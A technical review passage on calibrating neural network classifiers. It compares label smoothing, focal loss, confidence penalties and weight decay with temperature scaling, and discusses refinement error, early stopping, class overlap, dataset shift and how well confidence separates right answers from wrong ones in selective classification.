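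By contrast, Mukhoti and colleagues had found that focal loss gave a slightly lower ECE than cross-entropy after temperature scaling. They used a different rule for γ and different networks, and different training settings could easily reverse such a small difference. The evidence against label smoothing is stronger, because both groups found that it did worse than cross-entropy after temperature scaling.

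The networks were also small by the standards of 2021, although Wang and colleagues report similar results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a 110-layer ResNet. They relied mainly on ECE to measure calibration. They left changes in the data to future work, but noted that behaviour under such changes might matter most in practice.

Wang and colleagues did not test the confidence penalty of Pereyra and colleagues. They reasoned that label smoothing and focal loss both add an entropy term to cross-entropy, but this is only loosely true of focal loss, where the term appears in a lower bound. Label smoothing also penalises very low class probabilities and very large logits much more heavily than the confidence penalty does. The 2021 results therefore apply to the confidence penalty only by analogy.

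### What later tests found

*Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) repeated the basic comparison on CIFAR-10 with a smoothing share of 0.05. Models trained with label smoothing were better calibrated before temperature scaling, but those trained with cross-entropy were as well calibrated or better after it.

A broader test comes from Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*. They propose a training loss of their own and compare it with older ones on images, text and tables of data. They chose every method's strength by its cross-entropy loss on validation data, which avoids tuning on the test set. These are some of the ECEs before and after temperature scaling:

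| Data | Network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 50 layers | 0.025 → 0.006 | 0.040 → 0.014 | 0.011 → 0.009 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 50 layers | 0.059 → 0.016 | 0.014 → 0.025 | 0.027 → 0.021 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet, 50 layers | 0.058 → 0.020 | 0.046 → 0.025 | 0.031 → 0.023 |
| Helena (tabular, 100 classes) | Small feedforward network | 0.014 → 0.022 | 0.013 → 0.013 | 0.057 → 0.058 |
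| 20 News | Convolutional network | 0.057 → 0.021 | 0.023 → 0.027 | 0.046 → 0.045 |

After temperature scaling, cross-entropy had a lower ECE than label smoothing in eight of ten combinations of dataset and network, and a lower ECE than focal loss in nine. On CIFAR-100, scaling increased the ECE of label smoothing. This can happen because the temperature is chosen to minimise cross-entropy loss, which need not minimise ECE.

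So the reversal holds up well in ECE, but less well in the test cross-entropy loss, which also reflects accuracy and how well the outputs separate the classes. After temperature scaling, focal loss had a slightly lower test loss than cross-entropy in all four CIFAR combinations, although only one of these differences was larger than the variation between runs. On 20 News, label smoothing reduced the scaled test loss from 0.73 to 0.64 and raised accuracy from 76.9% to 83.2%. Its ECE was 0.006 higher, but most people would accept that for six points of accuracy.

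Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, filled two of the gaps Wang and colleagues left. They included the confidence penalty, which they called entropy regularisation, and they tested networks on data that differed from the training data in realistic ways, such as mammograms from other scanners or wildlife photographs from other places. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, using cross-entropy, label smoothing, focal loss, the confidence penalty, or label smoothing combined with the penalty.

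After post-hoc calibration, none of the other losses consistently beat cross-entropy, and there was no consistent difference between any of them. Roschewitz and colleagues conclude that nobody who recalibrates needs a special training loss, which supports the practical advice of 2021. But their results don't show that the penalties are harmful in general.

Without recalibration, combining label smoothing with the confidence penalty worked best on the changed data. For networks trained from scratch, the combination had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks, and on two of them its ECE was half that of cross-entropy. Neither method was as consistent alone. For networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models, the combination was best on six of the eight tasks, but it often worsened calibration on familiar data.

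The confidence penalty had a fixed weight of 0.1 in these tests. On the two tasks with two classes, this weight makes the loss on a known label lowest at a confidence of 0.99995, so the penalty put almost no limit on confidence there. A stronger penalty might behave differently after recalibration.

### Weight decay and the top layers

Wang and Zhang, who both worked on the 2021 paper, extended its argument to weight decay, which nearly all modern training uses, in *Calibration Bottleneck* (2024). They call one network more calibratable than another if it is better calibrated after the same post-hoc method. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with different amounts of weight decay. More weight decay improved the raw ECE up to a point, as Guo and colleagues had found in 2017, but the ECE after temperature scaling kept getting worse.

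They then looked for the part of the network responsible. They took a trained network, froze its layers up to a chosen depth, trained a new linear classifier on the output of the last frozen layer, and applied temperature scaling to that classifier. When they repeated this at different depths, the ECE after scaling fell through the lower and middle layers, then rose sharply in the last few. Those last layers added little accuracy, with a gain of only 0.14 percentage points from the 15th to the 17th layer of the 18-layer ResNet. Networks trained with different amounts of weight decay had similar ECEs in the middle layers and diverged only near the top.

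Wang and Zhang suggest that the top layers compress their input too much. To estimate how much information each layer kept, they trained a small decoder to reconstruct the original image from the layer's output. The reconstruction error jumped in the same top layers where the ECE rose, and it jumped more with stronger weight decay. This is a correlation, and many other properties of the top layers change along with compression.

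Their remedy gives more direct evidence that the top layers are involved. Progressively layer-peeled training freezes the network from the top down. They divided the 18-layer ResNet into 11 groups of layers and the 350 epochs into 11 equal phases, so the top group stopped training after about 32 epochs while the bottom group trained to the end. With this method, the last layers no longer caused the sharp rise in ECE. These are results for two networks on CIFAR-100:

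| Training | First network: ECE after scaling | Accuracy, % | Second network: ECE after scaling | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.026 | 73.8 | 0.027 | 74.6 |
| Stronger weight decay | 0.046 | 77.3 | 0.040 | 78.1 |
| Label smoothing | 0.044 | 76.2 | 0.051 | 75.1 |
| Focal loss | 0.012 | 74.2 | 0.011 | 73.9 |
| Layer-peeled | 0.009 | 75.5 | 0.011 | 74.2 |

Across eight combinations of four datasets and two networks, layer-peeled training gave a lower ECE after temperature scaling than standard training in seven, and higher accuracy in seven. Stronger weight decay and label smoothing each gave a higher ECE than standard training in all eight. The results were similar when Wang and Zhang replaced temperature scaling with a method that gives each class its own scale and offset.

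Focal loss is an exception to their earlier argument. On CIFAR-100, its ECE after scaling was less than half that of standard training, which agrees with Mukhoti and colleagues but not with the 2021 result on the same data. On the other three datasets, it was worse than standard training.

The case against weight decay also depends on the metric. On CIFAR-100, stronger weight decay raised accuracy by 3.5 points in both networks and lowered the cross-entropy loss after temperature scaling, from 0.99 to 0.92 in one and from 0.96 to 0.87 in the other. The recalibrated probabilities were better by that measure, even though their ECE was higher. On SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet, both the loss after scaling and the ECE got worse. Layer-peeled training, which used the same weight decay on CIFAR-100, was 1.8 and 3.9 points less accurate there than weight decay alone.

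Wang and colleagues ended their 2021 paper by proposing that researchers design training and post-hoc calibration together. Layer-peeled training does this indirectly, by preparing a network for a separate correction after training. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) treats post-hoc calibration as a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation is nested inside another, and turns it into a procedure that runs during training. It works with plain cross-entropy or with losses meant to improve calibration, so it doesn't require a penalty on confidence.

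## Is it sound to train first and calibrate afterwards?

Wang and colleagues claim that penalising confidence destroys information. Testing this requires a measure other than ECE, such as the cross-entropy loss. This loss splits into calibration error, which a later correction can remove, and refinement error, which no later correction can reduce. If the correction is good, training only has to lower the refinement error.

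### Proper losses

The split works for any proper loss, meaning one where no output has a lower expected loss than the true probabilities. Let ℓ(p, q) be the expected loss of the output p when the classes occur with probabilities q. The loss is proper if ℓ(q, q) ≤ ℓ(p, q) for all p and q, and strictly proper if equality holds only when p = q.

Cross-entropy, also called log loss, is strictly proper. If 70% of a group of similar photographs show a cat, the expected cross-entropy is 0.69 for an output of 0.5, 0.61 for an output of 0.7 and 0.76 for an output of 0.9. The Brier score is also strictly proper, but the absolute error is not. In the same example, the expected absolute error for an output p is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at full confidence (p = 1).

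Adding a confidence penalty or label smoothing to cross-entropy makes the loss improper, as does replacing it with focal loss. When labels are uncertain, all three losses are minimised by underconfident outputs, so even a model that reaches the minimum has some calibration error. Calibrating after training can correct that error, but how these losses affect refinement error is a separate question.

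### Calibration error and refinement error

Take all the inputs for which a network gives the same output p, and let c be the actual class frequencies among them. The expected loss on these inputs is

ℓ(p, c) = [ℓ(p, c) − ℓ(c, c)] + ℓ(c, c)

The average of the bracket over all inputs is the calibration error, and the average of ℓ(c, c) is the refinement error. With cross-entropy, the bracket is the KL divergence of c from p, and ℓ(c, c) is the entropy of c. Refinement error is therefore low when the output leaves little doubt about the class. Frederick Sanders made this split for the Brier score in a 1963 study of weather forecasting, and Jochen Bröcker extended it to proper losses in general in 2009.

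Calibration error in this sense is stricter than ECE, because it covers the probabilities of all classes.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, prove that refinement error is exactly the loss that remains after the best possible recalibration:

refinement error = min over g of the expected loss of g(f(x))

where f is the network and g can be any function that turns one set of probabilities into another. The proof is short. A recalibration function has only the network's output to work with, so it must treat all inputs with the same output alike. For such a group, the expected loss of a new output p′ is ℓ(p′, c), and because the loss is proper, this is lowest at p′ = c. Replacing every output with its c leaves a loss of ℓ(c, c) on average, which is the refinement error. Everything the replacement removed was calibration error.

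Therefore, no change to the outputs after training can lower refinement error. A reversible correction such as temperature scaling leaves it unchanged, while histogram binning can raise it by merging different outputs. The theorem also makes both errors easy to estimate. The refinement error is roughly the loss that remains after a good recalibration, and the calibration error is roughly the drop in loss.

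### A calibrated network that is worse

Suppose a two-class problem has equal numbers of easy and hard inputs, and two networks are each right on 99% of the easy inputs and 69% of the hard ones. Network A has a confidence of 0.84 on every input. Network B has a confidence of 0.9999 on the easy inputs and 0.832 on the hard ones.

| Network | ECE | Log loss | Calibration error | Refinement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
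| A | 0 | 0.440 | 0 | 0.440 |
| B | 0.076 | 0.386 | 0.048 | 0.338 |
| B, at a temperature of 2 | 0 | 0.338 | 0 | 0.338 |

Both networks have an accuracy of 84%, so A is perfectly calibrated. Its log loss is −(0.84 ln 0.84 + 0.16 ln 0.16) = 0.440. B is overconfident on both groups, and each of its rare errors on easy inputs has a log loss of 9.2, but its average log loss is lower than A's even before correction. A temperature of 2 turns 0.9999 into 0.99 and 0.832 into 0.69, which calibrates B too and lowers its average log loss to 0.338.

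No such correction can improve A, because it gives every input the same confidence. Any correction would only replace that confidence with another single value, and 0.84 is already the best one. The difference of 0.102 between the two refinement errors is an example of grouping loss, which arises when a network gives the same output to inputs with different true probabilities. If software may act alone only when confidence is above 95%, it would send every case to a person with A, and half of them with B at a temperature of 2.

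The 2021 argument is right on its main point, that anyone choosing between these networks by raw ECE would pick the wrong one. But a higher ECE after temperature scaling doesn't prove that a network has lost information. In the earlier example, the penalised network still had an ECE of 0.05 at its best temperature, while the overconfident network reached zero. Both networks separated the same two groups, so their refinement errors were equal.

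### When one temperature is enough

The theorem allows any recalibration function, but temperature scaling has only one adjustable number. Berta and colleagues describe a model in which one number suffices. The two classes are equally common, and their inputs are normally distributed with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. A linear classifier with weights w gives each input x a score wᵀx, and the logistic function turns this score into a probability.

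Within each class, the score is also normally distributed, with a mean of m or −m and a variance of v, where m = wᵀμ and v = wᵀΣw. By Bayes' rule, the true log-odds of the first class, given a score z, are

[(z + m)² − (z − m)²] / 2v = (2m/v) z

The true log-odds are thus a fixed multiple of the score. If m is positive, meaning that the classifier does better than chance, a single temperature of v/2m removes all calibration error.

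Berta and colleagues call 2m/√v the classifier's expertise level and √v its confidence level. The expertise level determines the error rate and the refinement error, and it doesn't change when all the weights grow by the same factor. The classifier is calibrated when the two levels are equal. For example, a classifier with an expertise level of 2 misclassifies 16% of inputs. If its confidence level is 4, it is overconfident, and a temperature of 2 corrects this.

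The late growth of logits looks harmless in this narrow model, because growth in length alone adds only calibration error. But if one class is more common than the other, the correction also needs an offset, and with more than two classes it may need a matrix of scales. In real networks, the best correction often varies with confidence, so temperature scaling leaves some calibration error.

### When to stop training

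Practitioners often keep the weights from the epoch with the lowest validation loss. Berta and colleagues object that this loss combines calibration error and refinement error, which usually reach their minimums at different times. In a typical image network, calibration error starts to rise while refinement error is still falling, so the epoch with the lowest total loss minimises neither.

They propose fitting a temperature after every epoch and keeping the model from the epoch with the lowest validation loss after scaling. This takes little compute. The log loss is convex in 1/T, so its slope crosses zero only once, and 30 bisection steps are enough to find that point.

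They trained two image networks for 300 epochs on three datasets, ten times each, and held out 10% of the training data to choose the epoch and fit the final temperature. The table gives the log loss on test data after temperature scaling.

| Data | Network | Epoch chosen by loss | By accuracy | By loss after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 18 layers | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
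| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 0.123 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 18 layers | 1.015 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
| SVHN | ResNet, 18 layers | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| SVHN | Wide ResNet | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

The new rule lowered the log loss by about 3% on CIFAR-100, clearly more than the variation between runs, and by 2–4% on CIFAR-10. It made no real difference on SVHN. On CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy by about half a point, from 94.6% to 95.1% for the smaller network. Choosing the epoch by accuracy did nearly as well as the new rule on CIFAR-10, but slightly worse than the ordinary rule on SVHN.

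They also tried the rule on 196 tabular datasets, with two kinds of neural network and with XGBoost, which builds its predictions from many decision trees. For each method, the rule chose both the stopping point and the best of 30 random settings. On the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples, it lowered the log loss in most cases. On smaller datasets, the results were too noisy to show a clear advantage. The benefit appeared at roughly 10,000 examples, of which 1,600 were used for validation.

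As expected, training stopped earliest on average when the stopping criterion was validation loss, and later when it was validation loss after temperature scaling. It stopped later still when the criterion was accuracy, but the resulting models often had a poor log loss even after scaling. Accuracy ignores differences between outputs that lead to the same prediction, so it is only a crude measure of refinement.

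### What this supports in the 2021 argument

These results support the view that training shouldn't sacrifice refinement to keep calibration error low, as long as someone will recalibrate the network. They provide much less evidence about penalties, because Berta and colleagues compared stopping points, not training losses, and all the image networks in the table had weight decay and data augmentation. Berta and colleagues describe the effect of regularisation on refinement and calibration errors as little explored.

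Their theory does vary regularisation, in logistic regression on data from the two-class model. There the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of examples, and weakening the weight decay stands in for training longer. When most features are about equally informative, calibration error is nearly always lowest at a stronger weight decay than refinement error is. The order reverses when a few good features are hidden among many poor ones. Choosing the strength by refinement error and then rescaling lowered the log loss by 2% in one example, and by up to 25% where the two minimums were far apart.

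So regularisation doesn't always worsen refinement, and earlier experiments with real networks support this. In Wang and Zhang's tests on CIFAR-100, stronger weight decay raised the ECE after temperature scaling but lowered the log loss. Label smoothing had the same effect in Horowitz and Gal's tests on 20 News. The log loss after scaling consists of refinement error and the calibration error that scaling didn't remove. If this loss falls while the ECE rises, the refinement error has almost certainly fallen.

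A penalty can therefore destroy information on one dataset but not on another. To check whether it does, one has to compare the losses after recalibration, preferably with a method flexible enough to leave little calibration error.

### Classes that overlap

Temperature scaling can also fail for a reason unrelated to penalties. Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, study problems with many classes, where some inputs could belong to any of a few classes. Their theorem concerns networks that have memorised their training data. On every training example, the labelled class's logit exceeds all the others by more than ln k, where k is the number of classes, and the other logits are close together. Chidambaram and Ge also assume that the labelled class's logit changes little near a training example.

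Suppose an input is equally likely to belong to class 1 or class 2, and the nearest training example is labelled 1. The network then confidently predicts class 1. Its other logits are all similar, so its output doesn't show that class 2 is more likely than class 57.

Temperature scaling can correct the top probability and still leave the others wrong. Suppose 100 classes form 50 pairs, the two classes in each pair are indistinguishable, and all the logits except the largest are equal. Each class in the correct pair then has a true probability of 0.5. The best temperature lowers the top probability to 0.5 but spreads the other half over the remaining 99 classes, at about 0.005 each. The KL divergence of the true probabilities from this output is 2.3, compared with 3.9 for a uniform guess.

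In general, Chidambaram and Ge prove that even a temperature fitted with full knowledge of the true probabilities leaves an average divergence of at least the order of

(1 − α − 1/k) ln k

where 1 − α is the share of a class's inputs that lie in an overlap. A uniform guess has a divergence of order ln k too, so they describe temperature scaling as asymptotically no better than random in this setting.

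The theorem applies to the probabilities of all classes, whereas ECE uses only the top class. In the example with 50 pairs, the ECE after scaling would be zero, because the top class has a confidence of 0.5 and is right half the time. A more flexible correction could also learn that class 1 is often confused with class 2 and move the missing half of the probability to class 2. But if the network is equally confident everywhere, no correction could learn which inputs lie in an overlap. That part of the loss is refinement error, and only a change in training can reduce it.

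One such change is Mixup, an augmentation that blends examples and their labels. Points in an overlap are blends of examples from both classes, so the trained model gives both classes a substantial probability there. Chidambaram and Ge prove that a version of Mixup that blends more than two examples at a time keeps the average divergence below a constant, regardless of the size of the overlap or the number of classes. Their proof needs further assumptions, such as wide gaps between classes that don't overlap.

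To test this on images, they made classes overlap by pairing them and giving a share of each class's training images the partner's label. The table compares the log loss of a 50-layer network after temperature scaling with that of the same design trained with Mixup and not scaled. The last column gives the log loss of a uniform guess over k classes, ln k.

| Data | Labels changed | Cross-entropy, scaled | Mixup | Uniform guess |
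|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 2.01 | 0.82 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 5.95 | 1.77 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 5.50 | 2.46 | 4.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 8.02 | 3.54 | 4.61 |
| SVHN | None | 0.69 | 0.34 | 2.30 |
| SVHN | 50% | 4.18 | 1.50 | 2.30 |

Mixup did far better in every case, but the temperature-scaled results can't reflect the best temperature. A very high temperature makes all classes nearly equally likely, so a well-fitted temperature should never do much worse than a uniform guess. Four of the six scaled losses are well above what a uniform guess would give. Scaling also reduced the loss by only 8–10% at every noise level on all three datasets, as if the search for the temperature had stopped soon after it began.

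The same problem affects their test on two overlapping classes of artificial data. The loss after temperature scaling reached 4.30, whereas giving each class a probability of 50% would yield 0.69. Ordinary Mixup also did worse than that baseline, with a loss of 0.82. These experiments exaggerate the weakness of temperature scaling, but the theorem doesn't depend on them because it assumes the best temperature.

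Chidambaram and Ge also trained their networks to zero training error without weight decay or data augmentation. They point out that temperature scaling has improved ECE much more in studies that used such regularisation. On unaltered CIFAR-10, their temperature-scaled network had an ECE of 0.23, while Guo and colleagues had reached 0.008 with a different ResNet. Some regularisation during training may be needed for later calibration to work if a network would otherwise memorise ambiguous data and treat it as certain.

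### Held-out data and its labels

Recalibration needs labelled examples that the network hasn't trained on. If a network classifies all its training examples correctly, lowering the temperature always reduces the loss on them, so a temperature fitted to those examples would make the network more confident. A small or easy validation set can cause the same problem if the network makes no errors on it. As a safeguard, Berta and colleagues mix a uniform distribution into the scaled probabilities, giving it a weight of 1/(n + 1) for n validation examples.

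A few hundred examples can be enough to fit one temperature, but confirming that the result is calibrated takes more. Fujisawa and Futami (2024), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis for Recalibration in Classification*, derive bounds on the difference between the ECE measured on n examples and the true calibration error. The bounds are tightest when the number of bins is proportional to the cube root of n. They then shrink roughly as n^(−1/3), with or without recalibration, so halving them takes about eight times as much data.

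Calibration after training also depends on the labels used. Datasets often record only the majority vote of several annotators, which makes a 60–40 split look unanimous. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compared temperatures fitted to such labels with temperatures fitted to the full distribution of annotators' answers. In all nine tests, fitting to the full distribution gave a higher temperature, between 1.3 and 3.5 times as high.

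The choice between the two temperatures hardly mattered for CIFAR-10 photographs, where annotators mostly agree. The Brier score against the annotators' answers differed by at most 0.003. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the average difference was 0.079. One large language model scored 0.318 with the majority-vote temperature and 0.265 with the other. These questions came from a collection chosen for its ambiguity, so unusually hard questions may account for part of the difference.

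### When the data change

A correction fitted to one dataset may not suit another, though some changes in the data do no harm. Suppose that in the example with networks A and B, hard inputs rise from 50% to 80% of the total, and both networks remain right on 99% of easy inputs and 69% of hard ones. B, at a temperature of 2, is still calibrated. A's accuracy falls to 75% while its confidence stays at 0.84, so its ECE rises from 0 to 0.09. A network with lower refinement error can thus also stay better calibrated when the mix of inputs changes.

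This is a case of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the probability of each label for a given input does not. Reweighting can correct for this by weighting each held-out example by how common such inputs are in the new data relative to the held-out data, then calibrating on the weighted examples. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states that this works only if the label probabilities for each input stay the same and the held-out data include every kind of input found in the new data.

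New conditions often bring inputs unlike any in the held-out data. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019), the standard early study of this problem, found that temperature scaling works on data similar to the held-out data but often fails after even a moderate shift in the inputs.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found the same failure with satellite and aerial images. They took 16 image models, most of them pretrained, froze their weights, and trained a linear classifier on each model's features for four datasets. They fitted each temperature on 400 clean images, then tested the classifiers on images with simulated cloud, motion blur or sensor noise.

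Under medium cloud, temperature scaling slightly raised the average ECE, from 0.400 to 0.403 for models pretrained on images of the Earth and from 0.241 to 0.251 for general-purpose models. The temperature was fitted on clean images, which don't show how quickly accuracy falls under cloud. At the highest cloud level, average accuracy was only 15%, and the classifiers were still overconfident.

Lehmann and colleagues tried two alternatives. Averaging the probabilities of several classifiers reduced the error somewhat under medium cloud, but increased it for one model under heavy cloud. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, which models uncertainty directly, roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. The corruptions were artificial, and the researchers did not retrain the image models themselves, so fully fine-tuned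 networks might behave differently.

In tests on eight realistic shifts, Roschewitz and colleagues found an easy way to improve calibration, which was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to the tasks, to the data used to fit the correction. The best amount varied, but about 10% of the size of the calibration set generally worked well. For single models, corrections fitted this way gave the best calibration on the changed data, whichever training loss the networks had used. The photographs helped even with mammograms and tissue images. Plain temperature scaling with the added photographs did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for changed data.

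This is probably because unfamiliar images raise the fitted temperature, which lowers confidence on every input. That would also explain why calibration on familiar data sometimes became substantially worse.

The photographs didn't help when Roschewitz and colleagues averaged the outputs of three networks. In that case, fitting an ordinary temperature to each network before averaging worked better. Correcting the average afterwards gave better calibration on familiar data but worse on changed data.

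## Can confidence still separate right answers from wrong ones?

If hospital software reports confident results without review and sends doubtful scans to a radiologist, its wrong answers need to have lower confidence than its right ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. Several training methods that improve calibration make errors harder to detect, and label smoothing does particularly badly. The confidence penalty has had much less testing, but a weak penalty seems to do little harm.

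### Selective classification

In selective classification, a classifier declines every input on which its confidence is below a threshold, and a person or another system handles those. Coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier accepts, and selective risk is its error rate on them:

coverage = P(c(x) ≥ t)

selective risk = P(ŷ ≠ y | c(x) ≥ t)

where c(x) is the confidence on input x and t is the threshold. In the earlier example of 1,000 predictions, 600 had a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and 400 had a confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60. Accepting everything gives a risk of 22%. A threshold of 0.8 lowers the coverage to 60% and the risk to 10%. No threshold can lower the risk further, because the remaining 600 predictions all have the same confidence.

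A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. In a CIFAR-100 example from *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018), a network has a selective risk of about 6% on the more confident half of its predictions.

The area under this curve (AURC) summarises it in one number, and lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes how to compute it: sort the predictions from most to least confident, find the error rate among the first one, the first two and so on, and average these rates. A more confident error is included in more of these rates, so it raises the AURC more. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* gives an error's weight as −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of predictions with lower confidence. An error at the 90th percentile of confidence therefore weighs about 22 times as much as one at the 10th.

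AURC also depends on the classifier's accuracy, whereas a second measure, AUROC, depends only on the ranking. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

### Calibration and ranking are different properties

As *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) points out, the trade-off between accuracy and coverage depends only on the order of the confidences. A network can therefore be badly calibrated and still rank its answers perfectly. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, where each confidence is the true probability of the predicted class raised to the 1,000th power. These confidences are far too low, but their order is the best possible. Conversely,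 the earlier network with a confidence of 0.84 on every input was perfectly calibrated but couldn't rank its answers at all.

Recalibration after training can even worsen the ranking. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), a version of histogram binning calibrated best overall but lowered AUROC in most cases. This method removes the ranking within each bin.

Temperature scaling keeps images in the same order of confidence when there are two classes, but not always when there are more. Suppose one image has probabilities of 0.60, 0.40 and almost zero, and another has 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19. At a temperature of 2, their confidences become 0.55 and 0.47, so the order reverses. The effect is usually small. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fitted temperatures on validation data for six combinations of network and dataset, and AUROC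 fell by between 0.2 and 1.8 points. Even when they chose the temperature on the test data, AUROC rose by less than 0.3 points.

### Calibration methods that make errors harder to find

Zhu's team had already tested several training methods in Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*. These were mixup, label smoothing, focal loss, a penalty on the size of the logits, and CS-KD, which makes a network's outputs for images of the same class more alike. The team confirmed that the methods improve calibration. Focal loss, for example, cut the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 0.041 to 0.016. But error detection mostly stayed the same or got worse. These are the AUROCs from the 2024 extension, in percent:

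| Training | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.1 | 93.1 | 84.9 | 88.5 |
| Mixup | 86.2 | 90.8 | 84.6 | 87.6 |
| Label smoothing | 81.4 | 83.6 | 82.4 | 86.8 |
| Focal loss | 90.7 | 92.2 | 84.6 | 87.7 |
| Penalty on logits | 88.2 | 91.9 | 82.1 | 86.7 |

Only focal loss beat cross-entropy in any column, and it did so in just one, by half a point. CS-KD, which appears only in the earlier paper, lowered AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 90.8% to 85.9% with the same ResNet design. ResNets trained on ImageNet showed a similar pattern.

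Label smoothing did the most damage on CIFAR-10. It raised the ResNet's AURC from 0.010 to 0.026, although accuracy only fell from 94.3% to 93.9%. At the threshold that accepts 95% of right answers, the network trained with cross-entropy also accepted 43% of its wrong answers, and the smoothed network accepted 46%. This difference is small, which suggests that smoothing raised AURC mainly by moving errors into the most confident predictions, where even a strict threshold would accept them.

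Zhu and colleagues explain the results by saying that label smoothing lowered the confidence of right answers, so it overlapped more with the confidence of wrong ones. They see this as a loss of the information about difficulty that Wang and colleagues described in 2021.

Scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs didn't help either. One of them, the energy score, had an AUROC of 76.8% on CIFAR-100 with the ResNet, compared with 84.9% for ordinary confidence. Misclassified images tend to lie between known classes, whereas unfamiliar ones can lie far from all of them, so a score that detects one kind may miss the other.

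Calibration can improve without making errors harder to detect. Zhu and colleagues propose training models to reach flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. They report that this lowers confidence in wrong answers, keeps confidence in right answers high, and improves calibration.

### Label smoothing when few errors are acceptable

Zhu and colleagues tested one strength of label smoothing on image classifiers, while Xia and colleagues focused entirely on label smoothing. Xia and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet and a small vision transformer (ViT-S) on ImageNet, and a DeepLabV3+ network on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which the network must classify every pixel. Between training runs they changed only the smoothing share α, from 0 to 0.3. They left out Mixup and CutMix, which also alter the labels, and kept the rest of the training simple.

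Label smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when the networks accepted nearly all predictions. As coverage fell, the smoothed networks quickly became worse than those trained with cross-entropy, and stronger smoothing widened the gap. With a 1% error limit on ImageNet, every smoothed network had close to zero coverage, because even its most confident predictions contained too many errors. In one street scene, both segmentation networks mistook part of the pavement for road, but the smoothed one was extremely confident there and the other was much less certain.

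Xia and colleagues tested the networks on less familiar inputs by mixing 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes. Each network accepted the 10% of images on which it was most confident, about 9,090.

| Network | Training | Errors on photographs | Errors on sketches | Error rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 94 | 74 | 1.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Smoothing of 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 5.2 |
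| ResNet-50 | Smoothing of 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 8.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Smoothing of 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 10.0 |
| ViT-S | Cross-entropy | 90 | 35 | 1.4 |
| ViT-S | Smoothing of 0.1 | 158 | 102 | 2.9 |
| ViT-S | Smoothing of 0.2 | 196 | 161 | 3.9 |
| ViT-S | Smoothing of 0.3 | 254 | 294 | 6.0 |

With smoothing of 0.3, the ResNet accepted about twice as many sketches as with cross-entropy (2,362 against 1,148), but more than five times as many errors. It got 27% of the accepted sketches wrong. The transformer showed the same pattern less strongly, possibly because it was trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for flat minima, but the two networks differ in many other ways.

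Smaller tests on CIFAR-100 and film reviews gave similar results. The effect was weaker on two tabular datasets, even with smoothing of 0.6, and the networks made too few errors there for precise curves.

### Why likely-correct answers lose the most confidence

Xia and colleagues explain the damage by comparing gradients. For some input, let pₖ be the network's probability for class k and qₖ the true one. The average gradient on logit k is

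cross-entropy: pₖ − qₖ

label smoothing: pₖ − (1 − α)qₖ − α/K

Subtracting the first from the second leaves αqₖ − α/K, which is the extra push that smoothing applies. A positive push lowers the logit. The predicted class has the largest logit, and its true probability is 1 − P_error, where P_error is the chance that the prediction is wrong. The push on the largest logit is therefore

α(1 − P_error) − α/K

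It is strongest when the network is probably right. Suppose that a network with 1,000 classes gives two predictions a confidence of 0.90, and α is 0.1:

| Chance of error | Gradient with cross-entropy | Gradient with smoothing | Extra push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.090 | +0.009 | 0.099 |
| 50% | +0.400 | +0.450 | 0.050 |

Smoothing pushes the safe prediction down twice as hard as the doubtful one. In both columns, the total gradient still lowers the doubtful prediction more, but smoothing narrows the difference by a fraction α, from 0.49 to 0.44. This explains why stronger smoothing does more harm, but not how much. A 10% reduction doesn't obviously explain why a network can accept almost no predictions at a risk of 1%.

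The argument also holds only if the network fits some inputs better than others. A network that learned the smoothed targets exactly would output (1 − α)qₖ + α/K, which preserves the order of the true probabilities qₖ.

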